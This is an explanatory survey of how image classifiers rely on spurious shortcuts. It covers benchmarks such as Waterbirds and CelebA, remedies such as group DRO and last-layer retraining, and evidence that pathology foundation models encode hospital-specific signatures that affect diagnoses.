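Labels for each example's domain are one source of further information. Invariant risk minimisation used them to reach 66.4 and 84.7 per cent in Lin and colleagues' experiment. This method looks for a representation on which one linear head is the best choice in every domain. Two domains were enough there because there was only one non-causal feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that in the linear case the method is certain to succeed only if there are more domains than non-causal dimensions. Otherwise it relies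 on non-causal features, and a classifier that used only those features could have a lower training error than the best causal one. Three hospitals would therefore suffice for at most two non-causal dimensions.

Ilse and colleagues use domain labels to choose among augmentations, reasoning that an augmentation which makes domains hard to recognise must be disrupting the features that the domain causes. Their algorithm starts from a list of ten, including changes to brightness, hue, rotation and scale. For each one, it trains a classifier to recognise the *domain* of an image, with that augmentation applied to the training images, and measures the classifier's accuracy on held-back images from the same domains. After five runs, it selects the augmentation with the lowest average accuracy, together with any others that are statistically indistinguishable from it.

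This is a sensible way to rank augmentations already known to be safe, but it can't establish that they are safe, because the algorithm doesn't use the label that the final classifier has to predict. Distorting the cells would also make hospitals harder to recognise, because their patients differ in cancer stage, and hiding the habitat would make cameras harder to recognise. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that the list of candidate augmentations depends on prior knowledge. They argue that an imperfect augmentation can still be worthwhile if it weakens the spurious correlation more than it damages the features tied to the label. Whether it does has to be tested experimentally.

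The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) sorts methods for learning stable features by the extra information they require, which is either domain labels or transformations known to leave the content unchanged. It suggests combining the two by treating each augmentation as a new domain. This would multiply the number of domains with little effort, but only along dimensions that somebody had already thought to vary.

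## Experiments with planted features

In ordinary data, nobody knows every feature that a classifier could have used, or how strongly each one correlates with the label, so experimenters build their own datasets. They take images with a known causal feature, plant a second feature that has no causal link to the label, and choose how often it agrees with the label. They then remove this correlation from the test data and measure how far accuracy falls. If two networks differ only in how often the planted feature agreed with the label during training, that agreement is the cause of any consistent difference between them.

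The experimenters also choose how strong and conspicuous the shortcut is, so their results can't show how common such shortcuts are in unaltered data.

### Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA

Colored MNIST, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), has the same correlations as the first version of Lin and colleagues' coloured handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, but the researchers flip a quarter of the labels at random. They then colour each digit red or green so that colour agrees with the label for 80 per cent of the images in one training domain, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test domain. The training domains have 25,000 images each and the test domain has 10,000, according to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021).

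A small network trained the standard way, by minimising the average loss over the training examples, correctly classified 87.4 per cent of the training images but 17.1 per cent of the test images. With grey digits, it reached 73.0 per cent on the test images, close to the 75 per cent that the flipped labels allow.

Following the colour gives the right label for 85 per cent of these training images. No rule based on shape and colour can do better, so the network must also have memorised some images. Colored MNIST unsurprisingly shows that a network will follow a planted feature that predicts the label better than the causal feature does.

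Waterbirds is more informative because the bird's species always determines the label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In training, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake and 95 per cent of landbirds in front of a forest, so the four combinations of bird type and background differ greatly in size.

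| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbirds** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbirds** | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test data, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

Sagawa and colleagues also turned CelebA into the hair-colour task described earlier, in which gender is the non-causal feature. The correlation was already in the photographs rather than planted, and the researchers only chose which attributes to study. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, report that 94 per cent of the images labelled "blond" show women.

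For both tasks, Sagawa and colleagues used a common image network, ResNet-50, already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

| | Training images | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| **CelebA** | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |

Average accuracy barely reflects failures in the smallest groups. Blond men make up less than 1 per cent of the CelebA training images, so a network that misclassified all of them would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. Training accuracy did not reveal the failures either, since it was at least 99.9 per cent on both datasets even in the worst group. The networks had fitted the exceptions in the training data without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

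Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, varied the planted correlation by rebuilding Waterbirds with the background matching the bird in 50, 95 or 100 per cent of training images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9 to 73.8 to 38.4 per cent as the correlation strengthened.

They also trained a network on birds against plain grey, so that it could not learn to rely on the background. Its worst-group accuracy on the usual test images was 75.2 per cent, barely higher than that of the network trained with the 95 per cent correlation. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently cause errors even in a network that never learned to use them. Low worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a learned shortcut unless it can be compared with the result of balanced training.

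The early remedy was group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. It requires a group label for every training example. With ordinary settings it reached 76.9 per cent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and made no difference on CelebA, because a network that fits every training example already has almost no loss in any group. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights to prevent a perfect fit, and group DRO reached 84.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 86.7 per cent on CelebA. The same penalty lowered the worst-group accuracy of standard training to 21.3 and 37.8 per cent respectively, because those networks could no longer memorise the exceptions and fitting the majority reduced the average loss more.

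Classifiers trained in the standard way still fail these tests. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) report that standard training reached worst-group accuracies of 25.1 per cent on Colored MNIST and 23.7 per cent (±21 points) on a modified Waterbirds. Group DRO reached 63.8 and 86.0 per cent on the same datasets. Their method trains a second network to recognise the non-causal feature, computes a heat map of the regions each network relies on, and penalises overlap between the two maps. Its best version reached 67.6 and 87.5 per cent.

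On Colored MNIST, a digit and its colour occupy the same pixels, so separating the heat maps can hardly explain the gain. Medina and colleagues also sample every combination of label and colour equally often. This sampling alone removes the correlation between label and colour, and it probably accounts for much of the improvement over standard training.

Classifiers that score well on the labelled groups can also lose accuracy when the data within those groups shifts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests in which the mix of species within Waterbirds' minority groups changed between training and testing. Worst-group accuracy fell considerably for most existing methods, even though the groups were defined the same way.

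### Simple features first

A network trained on Waterbirds could ignore the background and still classify every bird correctly. To find out why networks don't do this, Kirichenko and colleagues used Dominoes, a set of tasks based on a 2020 design by Shah and colleagues. The top half of each picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, which even a linear classifier can tell apart. The bottom half is harder to classify and shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the version. The bottom half always determines the label, while the top half agrees with it in 95, 99 or 100 per cent of the training pictures.

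When the two halves agreed in 100 per cent of training pictures, worst-group accuracy was zero in every version, because the networks followed the top half whenever the halves disagreed at test time. Nothing in those training pictures favours one half over the other, so the result comes from how networks learn. This tendency to rely on the simplest sufficient feature is called simplicity bias. With agreement of 99 or 95 per cent, the networks learned the bottom half well, though they still did better when the researchers blacked out the top half.

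The usual loss, cross-entropy, helps explain why a network that has learned the simple feature may stop there. Let the margin *m* be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class. The loss on an example is log(1 + e<sup>−*m*</sup>), and its gradient with respect to *m* has magnitude 1/(1 + e<sup>*m*</sup>). At a margin of 0, where the network is undecided, this magnitude is 0.5. Once the background gives an example a margin of 5, it falls to 0.0067, about a seventy-fifth as much. The network then learns very little from the example, even though it contains as much information about birds as before.

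Most of the remaining gradient comes from the exceptions. If 5 per cent of the examples have the wrong background and a margin of −5, each contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.993, and their total is nearly eight times that of the other 95 per cent. The network can reduce their loss either by learning to recognise the birds or by memorising the individual pictures. Memorising is easy with only 56 waterbirds on land. When there are no exceptions, as in the strictest Dominoes tasks, almost no gradient remains.

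Li and colleagues measured this effect on CivilComments, with toxic comments that mention Black people as the minority group. They tracked the average size of the per-example gradient, which determines how much a single example changes the network's weights. It soon fell almost to zero for the majority, while for the minority it started high and decayed later. This is consistent with the network first misclassifying the minority comments and then fitting them.

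### Retraining the last layer

Low accuracy in the minority groups could mean that the network never learned the causal feature, or that its representation contains the feature but the linear head gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguished the two by testing their Waterbirds networks on birds against plain grey backgrounds. The network trained with a 95 per cent correlation between bird and background reached 93.7 per cent worst-group accuracy, and the one trained with a perfect correlation reached 94 per cent. A network trained on grey backgrounds reached 95.5 per cent. All three could recognise the birds, and the background had been overriding that ability in the first two.

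These networks had already learned to recognise many objects through earlier training on ImageNet, but the Dominoes networks had no such pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues took the representation from each trained Dominoes network and fitted a new linear classifier to it, using pictures in which the two halves were unrelated. If the representation had contained no usable information about the bottom half, the new classifier would have failed. Instead, it was highly accurate on the digit and clothing versions, even where the original network had scored zero. With 95 or 99 per cent agreement, it came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three versions. The exception was cars and trucks with 100 per cent agreement, where the gap in difficulty between the two halves was largest.

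The same procedure is also a remedy, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting. One trains a network in the standard way, discards its linear head, and uses logistic regression to fit a new head on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The representation *z* stays fixed and only the class vectors *q* change.

Izmailov and colleagues gave trained networks new heads to find out what specialised training methods improve. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 per cent with standard training and 90.6 per cent with group DRO. After both networks received new heads, the figures were 91.1 and 90.0 per cent. Across six image and text datasets, including CelebA and CivilComments, no specialised method beat standard training by more than one or two points after this step. Group DRO therefore seems to help mostly by better weighting features that standard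 training also learns.

The same experiments showed that the choice of network and pretraining strongly affects the quality of the representation. A more modern network, trained in the standard way and then given a new head, reached 97 per cent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92 per cent on CelebA. Strong regularisation made little difference on most of the datasets.

Later work showed limits to this finding. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to its representations of the Waterbirds images. Worst-group accuracy was 60.2 per cent. Fitting the classifier to balanced data instead raised it to about 83 per cent, well short of the 91 per cent that Izmailov and colleagues obtained after training the whole network on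 Waterbirds. A new head can use only the information in the representation, which may explain part of the gap, though the experiments differ in other ways too.

This representation mixed information about the bird with information about the background. Removing the features that varied mostly with the background raised worst-group accuracy to only 67.7 per cent. Applying a linear transformation to separate the two, then selecting features again, raised it to 81.7 per cent. The transformation required a background label for every training image.

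Knowing the shortcut is the more serious requirement, because nobody can assemble balanced examples without knowing which feature to balance. Li and colleagues tried giving the classes equal weight, which does not require that knowledge. On Waterbirds, this left worst-group accuracy at 31.6 per cent, compared with 32.2 for standard training, because most waterbirds still appeared on water however often the network trained on them. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5 to 68.9 per cent. Blond people are a minority in that dataset, so balancing the classes also gives more weight to blond men.

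Even methods that train without group labels often depend on them indirectly. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose a method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set with many minority examples. Researchers who didn't know about the shortcut could not choose settings this way.

### Generative classifiers

Li and colleagues looked for a training method that would not require such knowledge. An ordinary classifier learns *P*(label | input), and may need only a shortcut to do so. A generative classifier learns *P*(input | label), a model of what the inputs in each class are like, so for pictures of gulls it has to model the gull as well as the sea. It picks the label for which *P*(input | label) × *P*(label) is highest.

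For images, they trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they added random noise and had the model remove it once assuming the picture showed a waterbird and once assuming it showed a landbird. They repeated this with 100 samples of noise and predicted the class with the smaller average error. For text, they trained a language model on comments that each began with a marker for their class, and predicted the class whose marker made the comment most probable.

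The classifiers were trained from scratch, and settings were chosen by accuracy on in-distribution data, without any knowledge of the shift. In the table, "shifted" means accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets. FMoW is a collection of satellite images, grouped by region of the world.

| | Standard, familiar data | Standard, shifted | Generative, familiar data | Generative, shifted |
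|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| **CelebA** | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| **Camelyon17** | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| **FMoW** | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| **CivilComments** | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better under every shift but scored almost 11 points lower on familiar comments in CivilComments. In the measurements described above, their gradients stayed similar for majority and minority examples and grew slightly during training, so the majority examples kept contributing throughout.

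Li and colleagues also tested other explanations. Larger standard networks did no better on Waterbirds, which makes size an unlikely cause. On CivilComments, they trained a standard classifier to predict each comment's words as well as its label, without giving it the label when it predicted the words. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4 per cent with this extra task, 35.7 without it and 61.4 for the generative classifier, so learning about the text was not enough to match the generative classifier.

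One part of the image system, the encoder that compresses pictures before the diffusion model processes them, was pretrained. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple compression computed from each dataset, accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17 rose to 93.8 per cent, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4 to 61.7 per cent. That is still nearly twice the figure for standard training, though some of the original advantage on Waterbirds evidently came from the encoder.

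A generative classifier cannot identify which features are causal. Li and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which the causal feature equals the label, +1 or −1, plus noise, and the non-causal feature matches the label's sign 90 per cent of the time. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method, gave the non-causal feature almost no weight after 16 examples. Logistic regression, its standard counterpart, needed thousands. When they raised the noise to 0.6, linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

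The reversal occurs because linear discriminant analysis gives the most weight to whichever feature is most consistent within a class. The same rule favoured the stain in the two-feature calculation. If the non-causal feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight with unlimited data is 5 per cent of the causal feature's at the lower noise level and 80 per cent at the higher one. The rule helps when the causal feature is the most consistent one, as the shape of a bird may be, and does harm when it isn't.

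Classifying a single picture takes hundreds of passes through a network with 395 million parameters, whereas a ResNet-50 has 26 million and needs only one pass. Li and colleagues say this is currently too much computation to be practical.

### Learning rates

A network's reliance on a shortcut can also change a great deal without any new method. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* trained the same networks on the same data at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. In most cases, training continued until the network classified every training example correctly. In the test data, the planted feature had no link to the label.

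In a different version of Colored MNIST, the digit's shape determines the label, and the colour conflicts with the label in 2.5 per cent of training images. Across the range of rates, a ResNet-18's test accuracy varied from 68.3 to 91.5 per cent. In Double MNIST, the label is the left-hand digit of a pair, and a brighter digit on the right is the shortcut. A ResNet-50's accuracy on this dataset varied from 42.0 to 95.7 per cent. Higher rates generally gave higher accuracies until training broke down.

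In the proposed explanation, the network first learns only the shortcut. Large steps then make its scores grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong about the examples that conflict with the shortcut. Suppose that these are 2.5 per cent of the data, and that the margin is −*m* for them and *m* for the other examples. Their share of the total loss is about 10 per cent when *m* = 1 and about 95 per cent when *m* = 5. A large learning rate would then have much the same effect as giving the conflicting examples more weight, without anyone having to identify them. The explanation requires some conflicting examples, so it does not apply where the shortcut always holds.

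Test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of the training loss that came from conflicting examples, which supports this explanation. The evidence is only correlational, because the learning rate also alters many other aspects of training. Other changes to training gave similar benefits. On Colored MNIST, the best learning rate gave 92.2 per cent accuracy, while changing the batch size gave up to 90.3, changing the momentum 91.2, and using a loss that emphasises difficult examples 91.8. Part of the case for large learning rates is a second benefit, that the resulting networks keep more of their accuracy when parts of them are removed.

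The effect was much smaller on real photographs. For a transformer, another type of image network, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 40.9 to 48.2 per cent, still far below what group DRO or a new head achieves.

If ordinary settings can shift accuracy by 20 points or more, a new method may appear to stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut only because the baseline was badly tuned. Results for standard training on Waterbirds vary widely between studies.

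| Study | Standard training on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | From ImageNet weights, 300 passes through the data | 60.0% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | From ImageNet weights, one pass | 6.7% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | From ImageNet weights, rebuilt dataset | 73.8% |
| Izmailov and colleagues | From ImageNet weights | 68.8% |
| Li and colleagues | From scratch | 32.2% |
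| Medina and colleagues | From ImageNet weights, modified dataset | 23.7% |

Comparisons within a study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between them.

The learning-rate experiments also included CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with no planted shortcut. Networks trained at high rates classified more test images correctly than those trained at low rates. Maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction suggested that the high-rate networks also relied less on backgrounds. Both results are consistent with everyday data containing hidden shortcuts. But backgrounds can be useful evidence, as habitat is for identifying animals in camera-trap photos. And without a known correlation to break, the experimenters could not measure how much of the improvement came from avoiding spurious features.

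## Observation of classifiers on data from new hospitals and sites

Hospital data contain correlations that nobody added deliberately. To study them, researchers leave the images unaltered, compare a classifier's results across hospitals, and test whether they can predict which hospital an image came from using the classifier's representation. This design can find shortcuts that exist in practice, but hospitals differ in many ways at once, so it is harder to establish what caused an error.

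The problem first became known in medicine through chest X-ray classifiers. In 2018, Zech and colleagues examined pneumonia classifiers with saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps highlighted hospital-specific details such as laterality markers, which label left and right on an X-ray. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used a generative network to produce altered X-rays, and concluded that COVID-19 classifiers relied on shortcuts instead of signs of disease. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies among many attempts to explain why medical classifiers so often failed at new hospitals.

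### Reading the hospital from the representation

Most recent evidence comes from pathology. A pathology foundation model is a network trained on many unlabelled slides to turn a patch of tissue into a representation. Developers usually keep this network fixed and train a small classifier on its representations for each diagnosis, so all of these classifiers can use any information about the source hospital that the representations contain.

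de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strong that trace is. They took 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar representations. Their robustness index is

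*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre),

with both counts summed over all patches. The numbers of patches from each centre set the range of this index. If a representation followed cancer type alone, about a quarter of the neighbours would still come from the same centre by chance, and *R* would be about 4. If it followed the centre alone, *R* would be about 0.25.

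Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only one of ten foundation models to score above 1. UNI scored 0.88 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A linear classifier trained on Phikon-v2's representations identified the medical centre that 99.3 per cent of patches came from and the cancer type of 83.0 per cent. For UNI, the figures were 95.6 and 71.3 per cent.

Models whose representations allowed more accurate prediction of the centre also tended to allow more accurate prediction of the cancer type. De Jong and colleagues suspect that some of the accuracy on cancer type comes from recognising the centre. This is possible because not every centre supplied every cancer type. The Greater Poland Cancer Center, for instance, supplied no patches of liver or lung cancer. But a more detailed representation would also improve both accuracies.

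### PathoROB and its successors

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 20 foundation models. Its benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes, such as tissue and cancer types, from 34 medical centres. None of the 20 models was fully robust, and their robustness varied widely. The researchers' institute, BIFOLD, reports that the hospital could be predicted from the models' representations with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy.

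PathoROB uses a revised index, which Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, set out in detail. It leaves out neighbours that share both class and centre with the patch, since either could explain the similarity, and neighbours that share neither. It counts neighbours of the same class from another centre (SO) and neighbours of another class from the same centre (OS), and computes

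RI = SO / (SO + OS),

again with both counts summed over all patches. Suppose that 30 of 50 neighbours share both class and centre, 12 share only the centre, 6 share only the class and 2 share neither. The original index is 36/42, or 0.86, which looks close to balanced. The revised index is 6/18, or 0.33, because only a third of the informative neighbours match in class. The break-even points, 1 on the original index and 0.5 on the revised one, mean the same thing.

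*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that PathoROB scores range from 0.463 to 0.877, with a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data. But a model trained on fewer slides can still score higher. In *HERO* (2026), Li, Amidi and colleagues report 0.892 for their company's model, which was trained on 575,000 slides, and 0.861 for Virchow2, which was trained on 3.1 million. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that further training raised the average score of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87.

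A model's score depends heavily on the data. Phikon-v2 scored 0.768 on oesophageal tissue and 0.619 on a set of TCGA tumours, but 0.019 on Camelyon, a version of the tumour task with patches from two Dutch centres. The patches from one centre are noticeably more purple than those from the other.

Grisi and colleagues found that the Camelyon scores are also based on a small part of the data. PathoROB finds the number of neighbours that best predicts the biological class for each model, then uses the median for all models. The median is 11 on Camelyon, and around nine in ten of those neighbours share both class and centre with the patch. Only 10 to 46 per cent of patches, depending on the model, have any informative neighbour and so count towards the score, which means that different models are scored on different patches.

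Their alternative gives every patch a score. It takes the average distance *d*<sub>SO</sub> to the five nearest patches of the same class from another centre, and the average distance *d*<sub>OS</sub> to the five nearest patches of another class from the same centre. The margin is

(*d*<sub>OS</sub> − *d*<sub>SO</sub>) / (*d*<sub>OS</sub> + *d*<sub>SO</sub>).

A positive margin means that tissue of the same class from another hospital is closer than tissue of a different class from the same hospital. The table covers six models. The first column comes from de Jong and colleagues' TCGA patches, and the others come from Grisi and colleagues' tests on Camelyon.

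| Model | Original index, TCGA | Revised index, Camelyon | Accuracy in identifying the centre | Patches with a zero or negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Virchow2** | 1.2 | 0.806 | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| **Virchow** | 0.93 | 0.751 | 94.4% | 22.1% |
| **UNI2-h** | 0.93 | 0.515 | 98.6% | 37.0% |
| **UNI** | 0.88 | 0.108 | 99.9% | 65.1% |
| **Phikon** | 0.84 | 0.009 | 100.0% | 90.5% |
| **Phikon-v2** | 0.74 | 0.019 | 99.9% | 93.2% |

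The centre can be predicted almost perfectly from all six representations, but the representations differ greatly in whether patches are close together because of their tissue or their centre. Even with a network trained only on everyday photographs, the centre could be predicted with 91 per cent accuracy, so a centre's signature is easy to pick up without training on slides.

Stain normalisation adjusts each slide's colours towards a common reference, but Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* that hospital signatures remained afterwards. The signatures appeared in several of the main directions in which the representations vary, so deleting a single direction would not have removed them. Batch correction instead adjusts the representations to make the centres more alike. In PathoROB, such corrections considerably reduced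 the risk of diagnostic errors, but Ebbert and Della Corte note that even stain normalisation and batch correction together did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

### From encoding to dependence

Even if a network's representation reveals which hospital the data came from, its predictions may not depend on the hospital, because a linear head can ignore that information. Showing that they do depend on it requires evidence about the predictions themselves.

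De Jong and colleagues looked for the influence of the medical centre in the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common class among its neighbours. They considered only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied patches. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of the neighbours that caused an error would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent of the closest such neighbours did.

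That is strong evidence about nearest-neighbour classifiers, which must use the distances unchanged, but not about linear heads. De Jong and colleagues found that patches the nearest-neighbour method misclassified because of the centre were also harder for logistic regression. This is weaker evidence, since a patch with too little tissue to identify would be hard for both methods.

A better test varies a correlation in the training data, as the planted-feature experiments do, but uses only real images. Researchers choose the training images to vary the correlation between class and centre, which they measure with Cramér's *V*. This runs from 0 (class and centre are unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). With two equally common classes and two equally large centres, *V* = 0.5 means that 75 per cent of the images follow the pattern, such as tumours coming from the first hospital and normal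 tissue from the second. If accuracy on uncorrelated test images falls as *V* rises, the classifier has come to depend on something that distinguishes the centres.

Kömen and colleagues built this test into PathoROB. BIFOLD describes one resulting error, in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue in training. Grisi and colleagues ran the same test on 20 models, training a linear classifier on each one's representations. Models with higher typical margins lost less accuracy as *V* rose, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The revised robustness index predicted the loss almost as well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92. So the arrangement of a representation predicts how much a classifier will depend on the centre, if the training data link centre and class.

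Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, studied whether the effect carries over from patches to whole slides. A slide is too large for a network to process at once, so a foundation model encodes its patches separately and a second network, the aggregator, combines them into one diagnosis. Combining many patches might average out the hospital's signature, but a signature present in every patch could just as well survive.

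One study tested six foundation models and two aggregators on four tasks involving skin, breast and lung cancer, each with slides from two centres. It trained classifiers on equal numbers of slides while setting the correlation between class and centre, *V*, to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then tested them on slides with no such correlation. Across models and datasets, accuracy fell as *V* rose, so the centre's signature in the slides affected the final diagnosis.

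CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on both images and text, stayed accurate on one breast cancer task even at high correlations, while most other combinations of model and task became much less accurate. BIFOLD also lists models trained on images and text among the best in PathoROB. This may be because captions and reports describe the tissue but seldom the stain.

Carretero and colleagues summarise each combination by its average accuracy over the whole range of *V*, weighting the classes equally. With the simpler aggregator, CONCH averaged 85.0 per cent across the four tasks, and Kaiko, the weakest model, averaged 67.3 per cent. This measure doesn't separate dependence on the centre from general weakness, because a classifier that is always 70 per cent accurate gets the same score as one that falls steadily from 90 to 50. KEEP's representations were among the two least influenced by the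 centre, but it scored only 54.8 per cent on lymph-node metastases with the same aggregator, perhaps because it was poor at that task from the start.

They also tried ComBat, a widely used batch correction method that estimates how each centre shifts and scales the representations and then reverses the change. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, aggregator and dataset, and the average change was −0.63 points. It raised the score in most of the lymph-node combinations and lowered it in almost all of the breast cancer ones.

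A likely reason is that the correction cannot cleanly separate centre from disease when the two are correlated. If nearly all the malignant slides come from one hospital, the average difference between hospitals is also largely the difference between malignant and benign tissue. De Jong and colleagues had predicted this kind of difficulty, arguing that because centres treat different patients, medically relevant properties such as cancer risk are likely to correlate with the centre, so the centre's influence probably cannot be removed afterwards without bias.

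### Signatures within one hospital

PANDA-PLUS-Bench shows that similar signatures exist within a single hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte divided nine prostate biopsy slides, from nine patients at the Dutch hospital Radboud, into patches of benign tissue and different grades of cancer. They could identify which slide a patch came from 81 to 90 per cent of the time using the representations of seven foundation models, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Accuracy remained high when they converted the patches to greyscale, so colour cannot be the only clue.

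Every model classified tissue more accurately on slides it had trained on (72 to 80 per cent) than on slides it had not (47 to 60 per cent). But each slide came from a different patient, so the signature may include real biology, such as the patient's immune response, and the fall in accuracy may reflect differences between tumours.

Models that encoded less information about the slide did not diagnose better. HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, had the features from which the slide could be identified most accurately, and it also classified new slides best. Virchow2 had the smallest share of neighbours from the same slide and tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides. This is not a clean comparison of training methods, because HistoEncoder had the advantage of larger patches that showed more of the surrounding tissue. But it does show that a model that encodes little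 about the slide can still classify poorly, since its representation may also lack information about the disease.

### What else changes between hospitals

The centre label in these studies reflects several differences between centres. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* lists tissue fixation, section thickness, scanners, imaging settings and patient populations alongside staining, and *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* adds tumour subtype and the mix of cases. In the tests with Cramér's *V*, a fall in accuracy therefore shows that the classifier depends on at least one of these differences, which may not be staining.

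Groups of patients can differ greatly. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* describes models trained on one group of American patients and tested on another. The average age was 51.5 in the first group and 58.6 in the second, and 52.0 per cent of the first group were Black, compared with 15.9 per cent of the second.

Differences in the mix of cases between hospitals can lower accuracy on their own. Suppose a classifier ignores the stain and detects 95 per cent of advanced tumours and 80 per cent of early ones at every hospital. It detects 92 per cent of all tumours at a hospital where 80 per cent are advanced, but 83 per cent at one where 20 per cent are advanced.

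Labels can also differ between hospitals. Ebbert and Della Corte cite studies of pathologists' agreement on prostate cancer grades, with kappa values of 0.43 to 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the pathologists at two hospitals use different boundaries between grades, a classifier trained on one hospital's labels will appear to make errors at the other, even on identical tissue.

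Grisi and colleagues' results give reason not to blame a learned shortcut for every failure at a new site. They trained a classifier on prostate biopsies from two centres, using the whole-slide version of Prov-GigaPath. Even when cancer and centre were uncorrelated in training, so that the classifier had no link between them to learn, it was only 54.8 per cent accurate on biopsies from a third source, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In the tests on patches, the margin also predicted losses less well at new centres (rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.85) than at familiar ones. The researchers expected this, because results at a new centre reflect both dependence on the shortcut and the general difficulty of unfamiliar data.

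The PLISM dataset removes differences between patients by matching slides of the same tissue that differ only in stain, scanner or both. In the HERO report, Li and colleagues measured how often the matching patch was among the ten with the most similar representations. For Virchow2, the rate was 61 per cent after a change of scanner, 31 per cent after a change of stain and 16 per cent after both. The stain and the scanner therefore alter representations considerably.

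Predictions can remain stable when the staining, scanner or data source changes. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that several foundation models were robust to controlled changes in the staining and scanning of soft tissue tumours, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* reports that most models had near-perfect results on a colorectal cancer task, even on sources left out of training. Because the visual evidence in this task is so obvious, a classifier may gain little from using the hospital's signature.

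### Shortcuts in multimodal models

Large multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text, can also use shortcuts in medical images. Janizek and colleagues studied how such models classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. They wanted to explain why, in an earlier study, adding worked examples to the prompt improved a commercial model's accuracy on darker skin but reduced it on lighter skin. Their method requires access to a model's internal calculations, so they used OpenFlamingo, a family of small open models. One of these models showed a similar pattern.

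The method, visual concept ranking, starts with a list of about 20,000 words. A separate network scores how well each word fits each photograph. Linear regression then finds the direction in the multimodal model's internal activity that best predicts a word's score. The researchers calculate how a small step in that direction would change the probability of the answer "malignant", and rank the words by the size of the effect.

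This last step separates the features a model depends on from those that only correlate with its answers. To test it, Janizek and colleagues trained models on synthetic images in which one feature was negatively correlated with the label, then examined them using images in which the correlation was positive. Their method correctly identified the direction of the feature's effect on the model in 92 per cent of cases. A method that used only correlations between features and labels was correct in 18 per cent, because it reflected the correlation in the new images instead of the model's behaviour. The ranking failed, however, for features defined by their position in the image.

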